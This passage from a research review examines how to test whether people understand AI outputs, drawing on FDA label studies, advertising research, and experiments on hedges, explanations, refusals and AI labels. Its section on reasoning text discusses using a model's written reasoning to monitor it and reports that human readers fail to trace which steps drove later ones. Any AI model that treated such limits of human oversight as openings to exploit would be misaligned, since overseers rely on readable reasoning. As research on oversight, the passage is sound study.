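Fixed options are good for identifying a misreading but too coarse to show most discounting. Ben ended at 60% and Clara at 75%, so both would choose option 2 for both questions. The experimenter can also ask for a number each time: "Of 100 people with this symptom, how many have nothing serious, according to the chatbot?" and "How many do you think have nothing serious?" Clara would answer 75 to both, Ana would answer 99 to both, and Ben would answer 75 and then 60. Another reader might answer 60 to both because she thinks the chatbot meant 60 and believes it. She ends up with the same belief as Ben, so only her answer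 to the first question shows that she misread the chatbot.

Paquin and colleagues tried the method on 396 American adults with obesity. Each saw one of three versions of a website for a fictitious drug, Calavert. The headline in the first version accurately stated that the drug works alongside a reduced-calorie diet, the second left out the diet, and the third read "stick to any diet". Participants marked whether they had seen various claims on the website and rated each claim from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true).

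The false headline increased the share of participants who said they had seen the false claim on the website that taking Calavert was the only thing they needed to do, from 15.1% with the accurate headline to 28.6%. Average belief in that claim was almost the same, at 2.00 with the accurate headline and 2.17 with the false one. For the claim that Calavert works with any diet, the share who said they had seen it rose from 29.5% to 66.4%, and average belief also rose, from 2.60 to 3.61. So the false headline misled people about which diets would work.

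Asking whether people "saw" a statement tests only whether they recognize it. Paquin and colleagues acknowledge that some studies will need a finer measure, which distinguishes between a message presenting a claim as fact and merely containing it. For example, all three versions of their own website had a footnote explaining that the drug alone was not enough, so the version with the false headline contradicted itself, and a participant could reasonably take the footnote as the website's real position.

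### Correcting for guesses

Some people who choose the right option will have guessed. If a share k of participants know the answer and the rest choose at random among m options, the share who answer correctly is s = k + (1 − k)/m. Solving for k gives

k = (s − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m).

If 70% of people answer a four-option question correctly, the estimated share who knew the answer, after correcting for random guessing, is (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 60%.

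An "I don't know" option reduces guessing, and the FDA recommends one because it gives people permission to admit they don't know. The estimated share who understood is then the share who answered correctly minus w/(m − 1), where w is the share who chose a wrong answer and m is the number of options, excluding "I don't know". If m is 4 and 70% answer correctly, 15% choose a wrong answer and 15% choose "I don't know", the estimate is 0.70 − 0.15/3, or 65%.

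Both formulas assume that anyone who doesn't know the answer picks at random. But when the wrong options match real misreadings, some people pick them without guessing, as Ana does with option 1. If the 30% who answered wrongly all misread the output as she did, nobody guessed and the full 70% understood it. If instead the people who didn't know could rule out two of the four options as silly, they had a 50% chance of guessing right, and only 40% understood. When many people have the same misreading, the formula can give a negative share of people who understood, as it does for the survey answers on Chrome's old warning.

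Measuring the guessing rate is better than assuming it. The experimenter can ask people who never saw the output to pick what they think a chatbot would say. If 40% of them choose the right option, that figure replaces the 25% in the formula. A score of 70% among participants who saw the output then implies that about half of them got the answer from it.

The correction for guessing applies to a group and can't be used to tell which individuals guessed. To sort people into those who understood and those who didn't, the experimenter has to ask each person several questions. Someone guessing at random has only a 1 in 64 chance of getting three four-option questions right, but requiring three right answers will also exclude some people who understood the output and made a slip.

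### Payment, visible outputs and self-ratings

Paying for correct answers gives people a reason to read carefully. In *Identifying Misleading Advertising*, Russo, Metcalf and Stephens (1981) asked a simple factual question after each advertisement and paid an extra 10 cents for every right answer. Payment works well for the question "What did the AI say?" because the experimenter has already set the right answer. But participants need to know that they are being paid to report what the AI said. If they think they are being paid to agree with it, the payment will distort their answers about what they believe. Paid readers are also likely to be more attentive than someone glancing at a phone, so their scores show how well people can understand an output when they try.

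The experimenter also has to decide whether the output stays on the screen while participants answer questions about it. If it disappears, a wrong answer may come from forgetting rather than misunderstanding. If it stays, participants can copy the answer to a recognition question from the text, so paraphrase and inference questions become more important. *The Cognitive Processing of Misleading Advertising in Young and Old Adults* (1987) reports that young and old adults were equally susceptible to misleading advertisements when they answered from memory, but that young adults were less susceptible when the advertisements remained available. It is sensible to copy the conditions of real use. A written chat usually stays on the screen, while a spoken answer doesn't remain available, and people tend to understand the same material less well when they hear it than when they read it.

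Asking people how well they understood would be easier, but Ana would give herself full marks because nothing in the sentence seems unclear to her. Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people about AI explanations and found that they often made up plausible assumptions, without realising it, to answer questions the explanations couldn't answer. They also cite earlier research suggesting that simplified explanations lead users to overestimate how well they understand an AI system. A self-rating is still useful alongside a test because it helps separate readers who know they are confused, and may ask for help, from those who are confidently wrong and have no reason to ask.

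Even a good test won't show why someone failed it. *Improving Security Message Adherence through Improved Comprehension* (Anderson, Bjornn and colleagues, 2018) makes this point about computer security warnings and proposes using eye tracking to study attention, semantics, syntax and pragmatics separately. In the chatbot example, skipping "probably" is a failure of attention, and taking it to mean "almost certainly" is a semantic error. Dan's mistake about the polite warning is pragmatic, because he knows what the word means but misjudges why the chatbot used it. Asking "Why do you say that?" after a wrong answer is cheaper than eye tracking, though people can't always report what they overlooked.

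### How the FDA tests drug labels

Medicine has an established version of this procedure. Someone who buys a drug without a prescription may have to rely on the label alone, so the FDA sometimes requires the manufacturer to show that ordinary people understand it. The FDA provides detailed but nonbinding guidance on how to do this.

The manufacturer first lists the messages that people need to understand. The most important are those with the greatest clinical consequences, such as who must not take the drug. For each message, the manufacturer sets a target comprehension rate before the study begins. The target should reflect how much harm a misunderstanding could do, so there is no universal pass mark. The study passes only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the comprehension rate is above the target. If the target is 85% and 88% of 400 participants answer correctly, the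 interval starts just below 85% and the study fails. The same 88% from 600 participants would pass, as would 90% from 400. A study with several primary messages normally has to pass on all of them.

Participants should include people with limited literacy, in proportion to their share of the US population. The FDA advises measuring literacy with a proper test because years of schooling are a poor substitute. It also notes that a trained interviewer can help people who understand the label but can't read the question, though the interviewer may lead them towards an answer.

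Questions about a drug label often describe a hypothetical person. For example, Sally is pregnant and wants to take the drug. According to the label, is that okay or not okay? A participant has a 50% chance of guessing correctly, so the interviewer follows up with an open question. The FDA also warns against offering "talk to a doctor" as an option, because people who don't know the answer pick it as the responsible choice. The same problem applies to tests of medical chatbots. Participants can look at the label throughout, but the interviewer shouldn't keep prompting them to do so.

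Understanding a label doesn't guarantee that people will apply it correctly to themselves. The FDA has separate guidance for testing this, *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013). Participants read the label and say whether it is okay for them personally to use the drug. Researchers then compare the answer with the participant's medical history, which they ask about afterwards so as not to give hints. The pass rule is the same, but the manufacturer has to choose which rate to apply it to. Suppose 1,000 people take part:

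| | Drug is suitable | Drug is unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses to take it | 760 | 60 |
| Chooses not to | 40 | 140 |

Of all participants, 90% chose correctly, but only 70% of the 200 people for whom the drug was unsuitable did. If the drug is dangerous for those people, the 70% rate is the one that matters. The FDA accepts either measure, depending on the main concern, as long as the manufacturer specifies which one in advance.

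One example in the FDA guidance comes close to separating comprehension failure from informed discounting. A 54-year-old chooses a drug whose label restricts it to people aged 55 and over. When the interviewer asks why, he explains that he knows the limit but will turn 55 within a month. The FDA lets researchers count this as a correct decision if they listed the exception beforehand and it is clinically reasonable. The man understood the label but chose not to follow it, and only his answer to the open-ended question distinguishes him from someone who misread the age. However, the FDA judges whether his choice is medically acceptable, not whether he accurately understands how much the age limit matters.

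Neither kind of study predicts what people will do at home, and the FDA says neither should include questions about what they intend to do. To study actual behavior, it recommends an "actual use" study. The FDA has also accepted that a label isn't always enough. Previously, a drug could be sold without a prescription only if its label alone could provide enough information. Under the FDA's *Nonprescription Drug Product With an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024), a manufacturer can add a further safeguard to make sure people choose or use the drug correctly.

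### Why a test needs people who never saw the output

Label comprehension studies usually have no control group. Many people already know that pregnant women should be careful with medicines, so they may correctly answer a question about a pregnant woman without having learned anything from the label. This is a bigger problem for a researcher measuring how an output changed people's beliefs than for the FDA, which wants buyers to know the right answer wherever they learned it.

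Russo and colleagues tested ten magazine advertisements, each containing a false or misleading claim, to make the case for a control group. Their 82 participants, mostly women from the Chicago area, saw some of the advertisements in their original form and others corrected. They also answered questions about products whose advertisements they had not seen. The table gives the percentage who held the relevant false belief for four of the products.

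| Product and false belief | Original | Corrected | No advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dole: a banana has fewer than 100 calories | 92% | 20% | 44% |
| Chevrolet Nova: the pictured car costs less than it does | 65% | 16% | 0% |
| Granola bars: they are more nutritious than they are | 82% | 56% | 87% |
| Carlton cigarettes: no rival is nearly as low in tar | 92% | 40% | 94% |

People who hadn't seen the granola advertisement were just as wrong about granola bars as people who had. Without the last column, that advertisement would look almost as misleading as the banana one. The banana advertisement clearly changed beliefs. It gave 85 calories instead of the true 101, and 13 of the 26 people who saw it answered exactly 85, compared with 1 of the 36 who didn't. Only two of the ten advertisements, those for Dole and Chevrolet, produced significantly more false beliefs than no advertisement.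 But with groups of 15 to 46 people, the study could easily have missed smaller effects. For example, 88% of people who saw the Kellogg's advertisement held a false belief, compared with 60% of those who didn't, and even that difference was not statistically significant.

Russo and colleagues argued that an advertiser can also exploit a false belief that people already hold. To detect this, they compared each original advertisement with a corrected version, and found six of the ten misleading. This is a different and weaker claim. The original Carlton advertisement left beliefs about where they were, while the corrected one listed the rival brands with the least tar and so taught readers something new. The drop from 92% to 40% therefore shows that a better advertisement would have informed people, not that the original misled them. Deleting only the misleading words gives a fairer comparison.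 The researchers did this with the granola bars by removing "wholesome", and reported a significant drop. But the drop was from 14 of 17 people to 9 of 16, for which p is about 0.10 on a standard two-sided test.

Experimenters also need a control group when they ask people what a message said. In Paquin and colleagues' experiment, 29.5% of people who saw the accurate headline reported seeing the claim that Calavert works with any diet. They may have misread the page, or already believed the claim and assumed it was there. If 35% of users attribute a false claim to a chatbot, the experimenter needs to know how many would have done so after reading a clear, accurate answer.

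Asking people a question can change the belief it is meant to measure, and a control group can't remove every such effect. Russo and colleagues give the example of a state lottery advertisement that dwells on the pleasures of spending a million dollars. If viewers are asked about their chances of winning, most will correctly say they are small, but they might never have thought about the odds otherwise.

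Johar (1995), in *Consumer Involvement and Deception from Implied Advertising Claims*, found that people who pay little attention to an advertisement may complete an implied claim only when a researcher asks about it, so the advertisement appears to have deceived them. Comparing them with a control group that never saw the advertisement won't reveal the problem, because the control group has no implied claim to complete. An open question such as "What did the chatbot tell you?" suggests less to participants, so it is worth asking before any question that names a specific claim.

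## How people read AI confidence, explanations, reasoning text and labels

Researchers have tested how people read several kinds of AI output, but few have asked people what the AI said. Some ask people for a number, some have them predict what the system will do next, and some record only whether they go along with an answer, so a poor score means something different in each case.

### Stated confidence

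People attach very different probabilities to the same hedge. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from a 17% to an 89% chance, with an average of 42%. A test that accepted only answers within ten points of 42% would therefore mark many readers wrong even though they use the word normally.

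How people read hedges also depends on the topic. They take hedges to indicate a higher chance when the event is common, and they take "possible" to mean more likely for deafness than for insomnia, even when the two are equally common. One explanation is that listeners expect a speaker to soften bad news and correct for it. Dan made the same kind of correction when he heard "probably not serious" as a polite warning. These studies concern human speakers, so they don't show whether readers also expect a chatbot to soften bad news. Numbers avoid only some of these problems. People treat multiples of five as round, so "65%" sounds like an estimate, while "52%" suggests a precision that the system may not have.

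Readers also disagree widely about how confident AI-written sentences sound. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), Tao, Yeh and colleagues had four LLMs answer factual questions at five levels of confidence, and sampled 10,000 of the resulting sentences. Five online workers rated each sentence from 0 to 100 for how confident it sounded. The researchers discarded surveys that differed greatly from experts' ratings, then identified the workers who had reliably followed one instruction. They kept only the ratings within one standard deviation of these workers' average for the same level of confidence. If everyone had read the sentences as these workers did, about two thirds of the ratings would have been kept. Only 12,762 of 50,000 were, or about one in four, and only 1,622 sentences had the three remaining ratings needed to enter the benchmark.

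Some of the discarded ratings must have come from tired or careless workers, but others came from people who read carefully and disagreed. The published averages therefore hide much of the variation that researchers studying misreading need to know about. An experimenter who takes a reference reading from such a benchmark should use unscreened readers to set the range of readings she accepts.

Asking an LLM is a poor way to predict how people would read a sentence. When Tao and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to give a number for each sentence, its typical error was about 14 points, even though the benchmark contains only sentences on which several raters agreed. A small model trained on human ratings had an error of about 7 points.

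The researchers then used their small model as a stand-in for the average reader, to compare how confident an AI system's answers sound with how often they are right. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the average gap for GPT-5 mini was 48 percentage points. GPT-5 mini got only about 20% of these questions right, so most of that gap is probably overconfidence. Telling it to hedge when unsure reduced the gap to 34 points. On two easier sets of questions, the gap without that instruction was between 25 and 29 points. No person read these answers, so the confidence figures are predictions of how an average reader would judge them.

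In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked participants to read a model's answers and explanations and judge how likely each answer was to be correct. Participants overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. Rewording the explanations to match the model's internal confidence (the probability it assigned to its own answer) narrowed the gap between perceived and actual accuracy.

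These judgements are the participants' own beliefs. Someone who gives an answer a 90% chance of being right may think it was worded as certain, or may have noticed the hedging and trusted the answer anyway, and the ratings don't show which.

### Hedges in more than one language

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou compared how the same people respond to hedges in two languages. For each of French, German and Japanese, they recruited 45 people who also spoke English. Each participant saw 60 difficult geography questions, half in each language, followed by only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...". For each question, participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They couldn't see the answer itself, so they had little to judge it by except the wording.

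When an answer opened emphatically, participants relied on it 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. When it opened with a hedge, they also relied on it more in Japanese than in English. Rathi and colleagues describe this as discounting the hedge, or ignoring the expression of doubt, which is almost the reverse of discounting the output.

The experiment measured reliance, so it can't show how participants understood the hedges. Japanese speakers routinely use expressions like "I think", and a participant may have taken one as ordinary politeness. Another may have understood that the system was unsure but relied on it anyway to avoid looking up the answer.

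Readers can also be right to ignore a hedge. Rathi and colleagues measured how often three models were correct when they expressed weak, moderate and strong confidence. The two Llama 3.1 models were about equally accurate at all three levels, so a reader lost nothing by ignoring their hedges. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it expressed strong confidence, but those answers were still wrong 11% of the time in English and about 15% in the three other languages. These models date from 2024, and the confidence that newer models express may match their accuracy better.

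Three raters sorted the expressions into weak, moderate and strong, and they often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.45 in English, 0.37 in Japanese and 0.26 in Mandarin, even though the researchers had chosen them partly because their ratings in a trial matched the researchers' own. A hedge in one language therefore may not have a reliable equivalent in another, and a study that translates its outputs needs a new reference reading for each language.

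Leaving out hedges still affects how much people rely on an answer. Rathi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied on plain answers even more than on emphatic ones. Plain answers are also common. Ulmer and colleagues describe a March 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review* in which ChatGPT had to identify news articles from excerpts. It was wrong 67% of the time but hedged in only 7.5% of its responses. The reference reading of a plain answer is hard to define, because "the capital is Tarawa" states no level of confidence. Someone who takes it to mean "certainly Tarawa" is going beyond the words, but people normally do this when a speaker states something without qualification.

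### Reasoning text

Many models write step-by-step reasoning text before they answer. A reader can treat this text as a worked solution and check whether each step is correct, or treat it as a record of how the model arrived at its answer. Some researchers propose using it as such a record to monitor what a model is doing. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell from the text which sentences influenced later ones.

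They used two models whose reasoning text is public, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, and 15 school-level maths problems that both models solved correctly. To find out which sentences had an influence, they edited the text and ran the model again:

1. They split the reasoning text into sentences and chose one as the target.
2. They deleted one earlier sentence, left everything else in place, and had the model write the target again, with random variation switched off.
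3. Another LLM rated how similar the new sentence was to the original, from 0 to 10. A rating of 2 or less meant that the deleted sentence had influenced the target, and a rating of 8 or more meant that it had not. The researchers did not use cases in between.
4. They repeated this for the other earlier sentences, except the one just before the target, because deleting that one would only make the model write it again.

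For each question, participants saw the maths problem and the reasoning text up to the target. The researchers had marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced the target, and participants had to pick that one. As a hint, they saw how the target would have begun if the influential sentence had been missing. The 80 participants answered 50 questions each. All had a degree and spoke English as their first language, and the best scorers earned a bonus.

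On average they got 29.0% right, compared with 25% for guessing. The lowest score was 12% and the highest 48%. Technical education, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no detectable difference. Pooling opinions helped only a little. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was the right one only 40% of the time. (The paper's abstract puts this at 42%.)

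The average combines two very different scores. Participants got 37.8% right on DeepSeek-R1's text and 20.9% on Qwen3's. Guessing would score about 25%, so the lower result on Qwen3's text means that participants were drawn to the wrong sentences. With only about 25 questions per model, though, the difference between the models may be partly due to the choice of questions.

One of the questions shows what may have drawn people to a wrong answer. James runs three sprints of 60 metres three times a week, and the model has to work out the total distance. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One of the four candidates restates the problem, including the 60 metres, and another reads "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The right answer is the remark about breaking the problem down, though the restatement is a natural choice. When the researchers deleted the restatement, the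 model could still find the figure in the problem. When they deleted the remark, the model wrote a sentence about what to work out first.

Someone who picks the restatement correctly sees that it contains the information in the target sentence, but wrongly assumes that the model needed it to write the target. In another question, where 25% of the 16 remaining students in a dance class take jazz, the same sentence both contains the information and influences the target. That sentence proposes calculating 25% of 16, and the target divides 16 by 4. Most participants chose it. Even then, when the sentence was deleted, the model started multiplying by 0.25 instead, which gives the same result.

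So the study is good evidence that people can't reliably work out by reading which sentence made the model write another, at least for these models and problems. If the reference reading of a reasoning text is "this is how the computation went", readers mostly fail to reach it. The study is much weaker evidence on whether they understand the content. Nobody asked participants how far James runs, whether the working was correct, or what the model had concluded, though most would presumably have known, since the problems were easy. Nobody asked, either, whether they would have taken the text for a record of the computation if they hadn't been told to look for influences.

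The deletion method also measures influence narrowly. If two sentences both state that a sprint is 60 metres, deleting either one may change nothing, even if the model would have gone wrong with both deleted. Deleting a sentence may also have no effect if it shaped the target through another sentence that is kept. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that looking for a single direct influence simplifies a more complex process. A reader who follows the overall argument might therefore do badly on this test and still notice a plan to do something the model shouldn't. Testing for that would require a different experiment, in which some reasoning texts contain such a plan and participants have to find it.

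### Explanations that are correct but do not produce understanding

An explanation of an AI system's decision can be false, and people can also misunderstand a true one. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied how correct an explanation was and measured what 200 people learned from it. Participants saw a wiggly line and predicted whether an AI would put it in class A or class B. Lines with a particular kind of peak belonged to A, and lines with a valley of the same size belonged to B. The peak or valley was hard to spot because the rest of the line also rose and fell at random. The explanation was coloured shading that marked the parts of the line the AI had supposedly used.

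The researchers simulated the AI's decisions instead of using a real AI, so that they would know the true rule and could control the shading exactly. For one group the shading covered the important part completely, and for the others it was shifted to overlap that part by 85%, 70% or 55%. Everyone practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the AI's decision on 20 new ones without feedback. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

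| Overlap of shading with the important part | Correct predictions (chance: 50%) | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Even with perfectly placed shading, the average score of 69% combines two groups. Of the 51 participants, 23 predicted at least 16 of the AI's 20 decisions correctly, which fewer than one person in a hundred would manage by guessing, while some of the others scored close to chance. Those 23 learned how to predict the AI from a correct explanation, but many of the others learned little or nothing from the shading, which showed them where to look but not what to look for.

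Of the 23 good predictors, only 12 could name the pattern. Nine described a wrong one and two reported none. These 11 may have learned to recognise something they couldn't put into words, or the researchers may have misjudged some short answers, since two people marking the answers independently agreed on 86.5% of them. Either way, an experimenter would conclude that 14 people had understood if they asked only for a paraphrase, but 23 if they asked only for predictions.

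Participants were poor judges of their own understanding. When the shading was perfectly placed, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% and 55% overlap, hardly anyone understood it, but 40% and 37% still agreed that they did. Ratings of understanding and of the explanation's other qualities correlated weakly to moderately with prediction scores in the group with correct shading, and mostly did not correlate with them in the other groups.

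Participants who scored low at 70% and 55% may still have understood the explanation. Shifted shading partly covered an irrelevant stretch of the line, so a participant who read it accurately would have named the wrong pattern. Baer and colleagues note this and count such an answer as incorrect, because they wanted to know whether people had found the AI's real rule. Such a participant would have understood a false output and been misled by it. The experiment can't show how much the false shading lowered scores, because every group saw shading of some kind. People who saw none might also have scored about 50%.

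### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

Readers can also understand an explanation fully and still infer something that isn't in it. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 people in the UK four kinds of explanation for a system that predicts the risk of disease. A feature importance chart ranked the measurements by how much they affected the system's predictions overall. A decision map showed how one person's result would change with two of the measurements, such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). A counterfactual described a small change that would have produced a different result. The fourth explanation was the model itself, as either an equation or a decision tree.

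For each one, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation showed whether one statement was true but not whether the other was. For example, the decision map shows what happens if a person's glucose rises, but not whether glucose and BMI matter most among the seven measurements. Guessing would be right one time in three. The paper's text gives the percentages in the middle column below and the 39%. The other three figures are approximate and derived from the paper's regression.

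| Explanation | Correctly judged what it settles | Recognised what it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Decision map | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The two explanations that people understood best were also the ones from which they drew the most unsupported conclusions. When an explanation didn't settle whether a statement was true, people who wrongly judged it true or false were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't tell. For statements that the explanation did settle, confident participants were more often right.

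The finding about confidence is weaker than it looks, because someone who isn't sure what the explanation shows may choose "cannot infer" for lack of a better answer and report low confidence. Her answer is correct even though she hasn't recognized the explanation's limits. People may also use outside knowledge to judge some of the open statements. One is that raising a person's BMI and insulin would increase the predicted risk of diabetes, which many people would call true without looking at the chart.

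The study also used only one open statement for each kind of explanation, so the comparison between easy and hard explanations rests on four statements that may differ in difficulty. Participants who did well on the settled statements did no worse on the open ones than other participants. The study therefore doesn't show that understanding an explanation causes people to over-read it, only that a good score on the content is little indication of whether someone knows what the explanation leaves open.

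Xuan and colleagues' 2026 study of credit applications gives stronger evidence because it asked more questions. Each of the 316 participants saw either a feature importance chart for a single applicant or a set of curves showing how that applicant's score would change with each feature. They answered ten questions about new applicants, and the correct answer to six was "cannot tell from this explanation". Without any help, participants recognised this 28.7% of the time with the chart and 16.4% with the curves. On the questions that the explanation did answer, they were right 67.6% of the time with the chart and about 76% with the curves.

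The interviews before this test show how the mistakes arise. All nine interviewees tried to work out from the curves which feature had mattered most. One reasoned that the steepest curve must belong to the most important feature. But a steep curve shows how the score would change if the feature changed, not how much the feature's present value contributed to the score. Seven interviewees similarly assumed that the features a counterfactual proposed changing were the important ones.

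Giving interviewees the missing information often didn't correct them. When they saw all three explanations side by side, some kept using their favourite for everything and treated its agreement with another explanation as proof that they had read it correctly. One interviewee saw an explanation that did rank the features but still wanted to get the ranking from the curves.

Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that told people when their question went beyond the explanation they were viewing. Participants practised with it and then took the test without it. They recognised unanswerable questions 49.7% of the time for the chart and 34.3% for the curves. Among those who practised with a fuller version, which also gave them a second explanation that did answer their question, the rates were 65.7% and 60.6%.

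People who had used the fuller version of the chatbot also did better on the answerable questions, where "cannot tell" was always wrong, so the chatbot hadn't merely taught them to tick that option by repeating it. Participants also asked unanswerable questions of their own. By an LLM's count, which the researchers treat as exploratory, 77.5% of what they asked the chatbot was beyond the explanation they were looking at. People over-read explanations partly because the explanations don't contain what they want to know.

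### Refusals

Tao and colleagues told their raters to give a confidence of 0 to any sentence that declined to answer, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't definitively answer that", but some raters gave 100. These raters may have missed the instruction, or they may have rated how sure the system was that it couldn't answer. The researchers don't explain why these raters read the refusals differently. They used these sentences to identify careful workers, so they left such raters out of that group.

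There is little research on what people take refusals to mean, and a score from 0 to 100 can't capture the misreadings that matter most. Suppose Ana asks whether she can take two medicines together and the chatbot declines to say. She might conclude that the system doesn't know, that nobody knows, that its developer has forbidden it to give medical advice, or that the combination is dangerous. All four readings are consistent with getting no answer. If the real reason is the developer's policy and Ana decides that the combination is dangerous, the refusal has led her to an unfounded belief about the medicines.

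A comprehension test for refusals should therefore ask why the system declined and include "it gave no reason" as a possible answer. The studies of explanations suggest that many people would skip that answer and supply a reason of their own.

### "AI-generated" labels

A short label leaves much about an output unexplained. *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even if True or Human-Made, Because They Assume Full AI Automation* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and UK. Labeling headlines as AI-generated made participants rate them as less accurate. Altay and Gilardi attribute this to participants assuming that an AI had written the headlines entirely by itself, with no human supervision.

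Whether this is a comprehension failure depends on what the publisher did. Suppose a journalist writes a story and uses an AI system to shorten the headline, which the publisher then labels "AI-generated". A reader who assumes that no person was involved has a false belief about how the headline was produced. But that is a reasonable interpretation of the words, so competent readers would probably share it. It would then be correct under a reference reading based on their agreement, and the label would have misled people who understood it. If an AI system had written and published the headline unsupervised, the same interpretation would be true.

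An "AI-generated" label on a headline doesn't mean that the headline is false. A reader may conclude that it is probably wrong because she mistakes the label for a warning about accuracy, or because she knows that the label concerns authorship and distrusts what AI systems write. Accuracy ratings look the same in both cases. To identify readers who misunderstand the label, an experimenter has to ask what they can learn from it about who wrote the headline, who checked it and whether it is true, and count "nothing" as the correct answer to the last question.

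## How to measure discounting and whether it is informed

Once researchers know what a participant thinks the AI said, they can measure how much of it she accepted. In the usual procedure, she answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer and then answers again. If all three answers are numbers, her weight of advice is

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

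A weight of 0 means that she kept her first answer, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted the AI's.

Suppose Eva estimates a 20% chance that a flight will be late, an AI system forecasts 80%, and she revises her estimate to 35%. She has moved 15 of the 60 points between her first estimate and the advice, so her weight of advice is 0.25. Finn makes the same revision, so his weight of advice is 0.25 too. But the system's reply also mentioned that 35% of the airline's flights are late, and Finn mistook that figure for the forecast and fully accepted it.

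To tell Eva and Finn apart, the experimenter has to replace the advice in the formula with the attributed claim. Eva's weight is still (35 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 0.25, but Finn's becomes (35 − 20) / (35 − 20) = 1. Evidence that the system forecasts well might move Eva but would not move Finn, who already trusts it. In McGuire's terms, the corrected weight measures yielding, and Finn's 45-point misreading is a failure of reception. The uncorrected weight is still worth reporting because it measures how far people moved towards what the AI actually said, whatever the reason.

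The correction works only if people report the attributed claim independently of their own answer. Someone who has forgotten the forecast and has just typed 35% may guess that the AI said something like 35%, which would make her look like Finn. Asking what the AI said before asking for the final answer reduces this risk, but it may prompt people to reread the reply. Giving half the participants each order shows how much the order matters.

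### Where the formula breaks down

When the advice is close to the participant's first answer, the formula divides by a very small number. If Eva starts at 78%, the AI says 80% and she ends at 70%, her weight of advice is −4. If she starts at 80%, the weight is undefined, even though the advice may have made her surer of her answer. Substituting the attributed claim for the actual advice can create the same problem, since a participant may misread the advice as close to her own view.

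A few such cases can ruin an average. Suppose that one participant moves 15 points towards advice 60 points away, and another moves 8 points away from advice 2 points away. Their weights are 0.25 and −4, with a mean of about −1.9. An experimenter can leave out cases where the distance is below a limit that she set beforehand, but she then loses the people who already agreed with the AI. Or she can keep everyone and estimate a single weight:

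sum of (movement × distance) / sum of (distance²).

This average counts each person's weight in proportion to the square of the distance. For these two participants it gives 0.245, so the second hardly affects it. Either kind of average can hide differences between people. A mean of 0.5 may come from a group in which everyone moved halfway toward the advice, or from one in which half ignored the advice and half adopted it.

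People also change their answers for reasons unrelated to the AI. Someone who hastily answers 20% may say 28% a minute later, and if the AI said 80%, the formula counts the 8 points as acceptance. A group that answers twice without seeing any advice shows how much of the movement would have happened anyway.

A user who moves away from the advice has a negative weight. Some analysts round negative weights up to 0, which hides several different reactions. On a yes-or-no question, moving away is correct if the AI is wrong more than half the time. The user may also have moved away because they misread the advice.

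In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), misreading explains a good part of users' apparent resistance to AI responses. In the study, 304 people in the US each rated 24 statements, half factual and half matters of opinion, on a scale from 0% (certainly false, or complete disagreement) to 100%. For each statement, they then read an AI-generated response for or against it, marked which side they thought the AI had taken, and rated the statement again. In 19.3% of cases, they moved away from the AI's actual position. When the researchers scored the same answers against the position participants thought the AI had taken, the figure fell to 12.2%.

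Participants mistook the AI's side in only 9.8% of cases, but they moved away from its actual position in 75% of those cases, compared with 13% of the others. The true misreading rate may be somewhat higher, because the researchers excluded ten people who got most of the factual statements wrong even though the AI always answered those correctly.

A two-option question identifies only the people who got the direction of the AI's claim wrong. Some of the remaining 12.2% may have understood the AI correctly. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the 2016 Olympics were in Rio, reads an AI response that "it might be" Rio, and drops to 80%. By Wu and colleagues' measure, she has moved away from an AI that agrees with her. But if she took the hedge to mean about 65%, she has moved towards the AI's claim, giving it a weight of (80 − 90) / (65 − 90) = 0.4. Consistent with this explanation, participants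 moved away more often after hedged responses (22.7%) than after the others (about 18%). Wu and colleagues suggest instead that hedging erodes trust, which would produce the same pattern. Asking participants what probability they thought the AI expressed would help to distinguish the two explanations.

Their main measure of movement is the number of points a person moves towards the AI's side, so it requires no division and suits responses that contain no number. Its drawback is that people's room to move depends on where they start, so someone already at 95% can go up by only 5 points.

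### The answer that a reliability belief implies

To tell whether a weight of 0.25 means Eva was too sceptical, the experimenter also needs to know how reliable she believed the AI was and what answer that belief implies. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, asked participants to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right on the next task.

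Suppose the system gives Eva a flat verdict, "yes, the flight will be late", after she has put the chance at 20%. If she believes that it is right 70% of the time, both for flights that turn out late and for flights that turn out on time, Bayes' rule gives

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.37.

Out of 100 such flights, 20 are late, and the system outputs "yes" for 14 of them. It also wrongly outputs "yes" for 24 of the 80 on-time flights, so only 14 of its 38 "yes" outputs (37%) are right. If Eva believes the system is right 90% of the time, the same calculation gives 18 right out of 26, or 69%.

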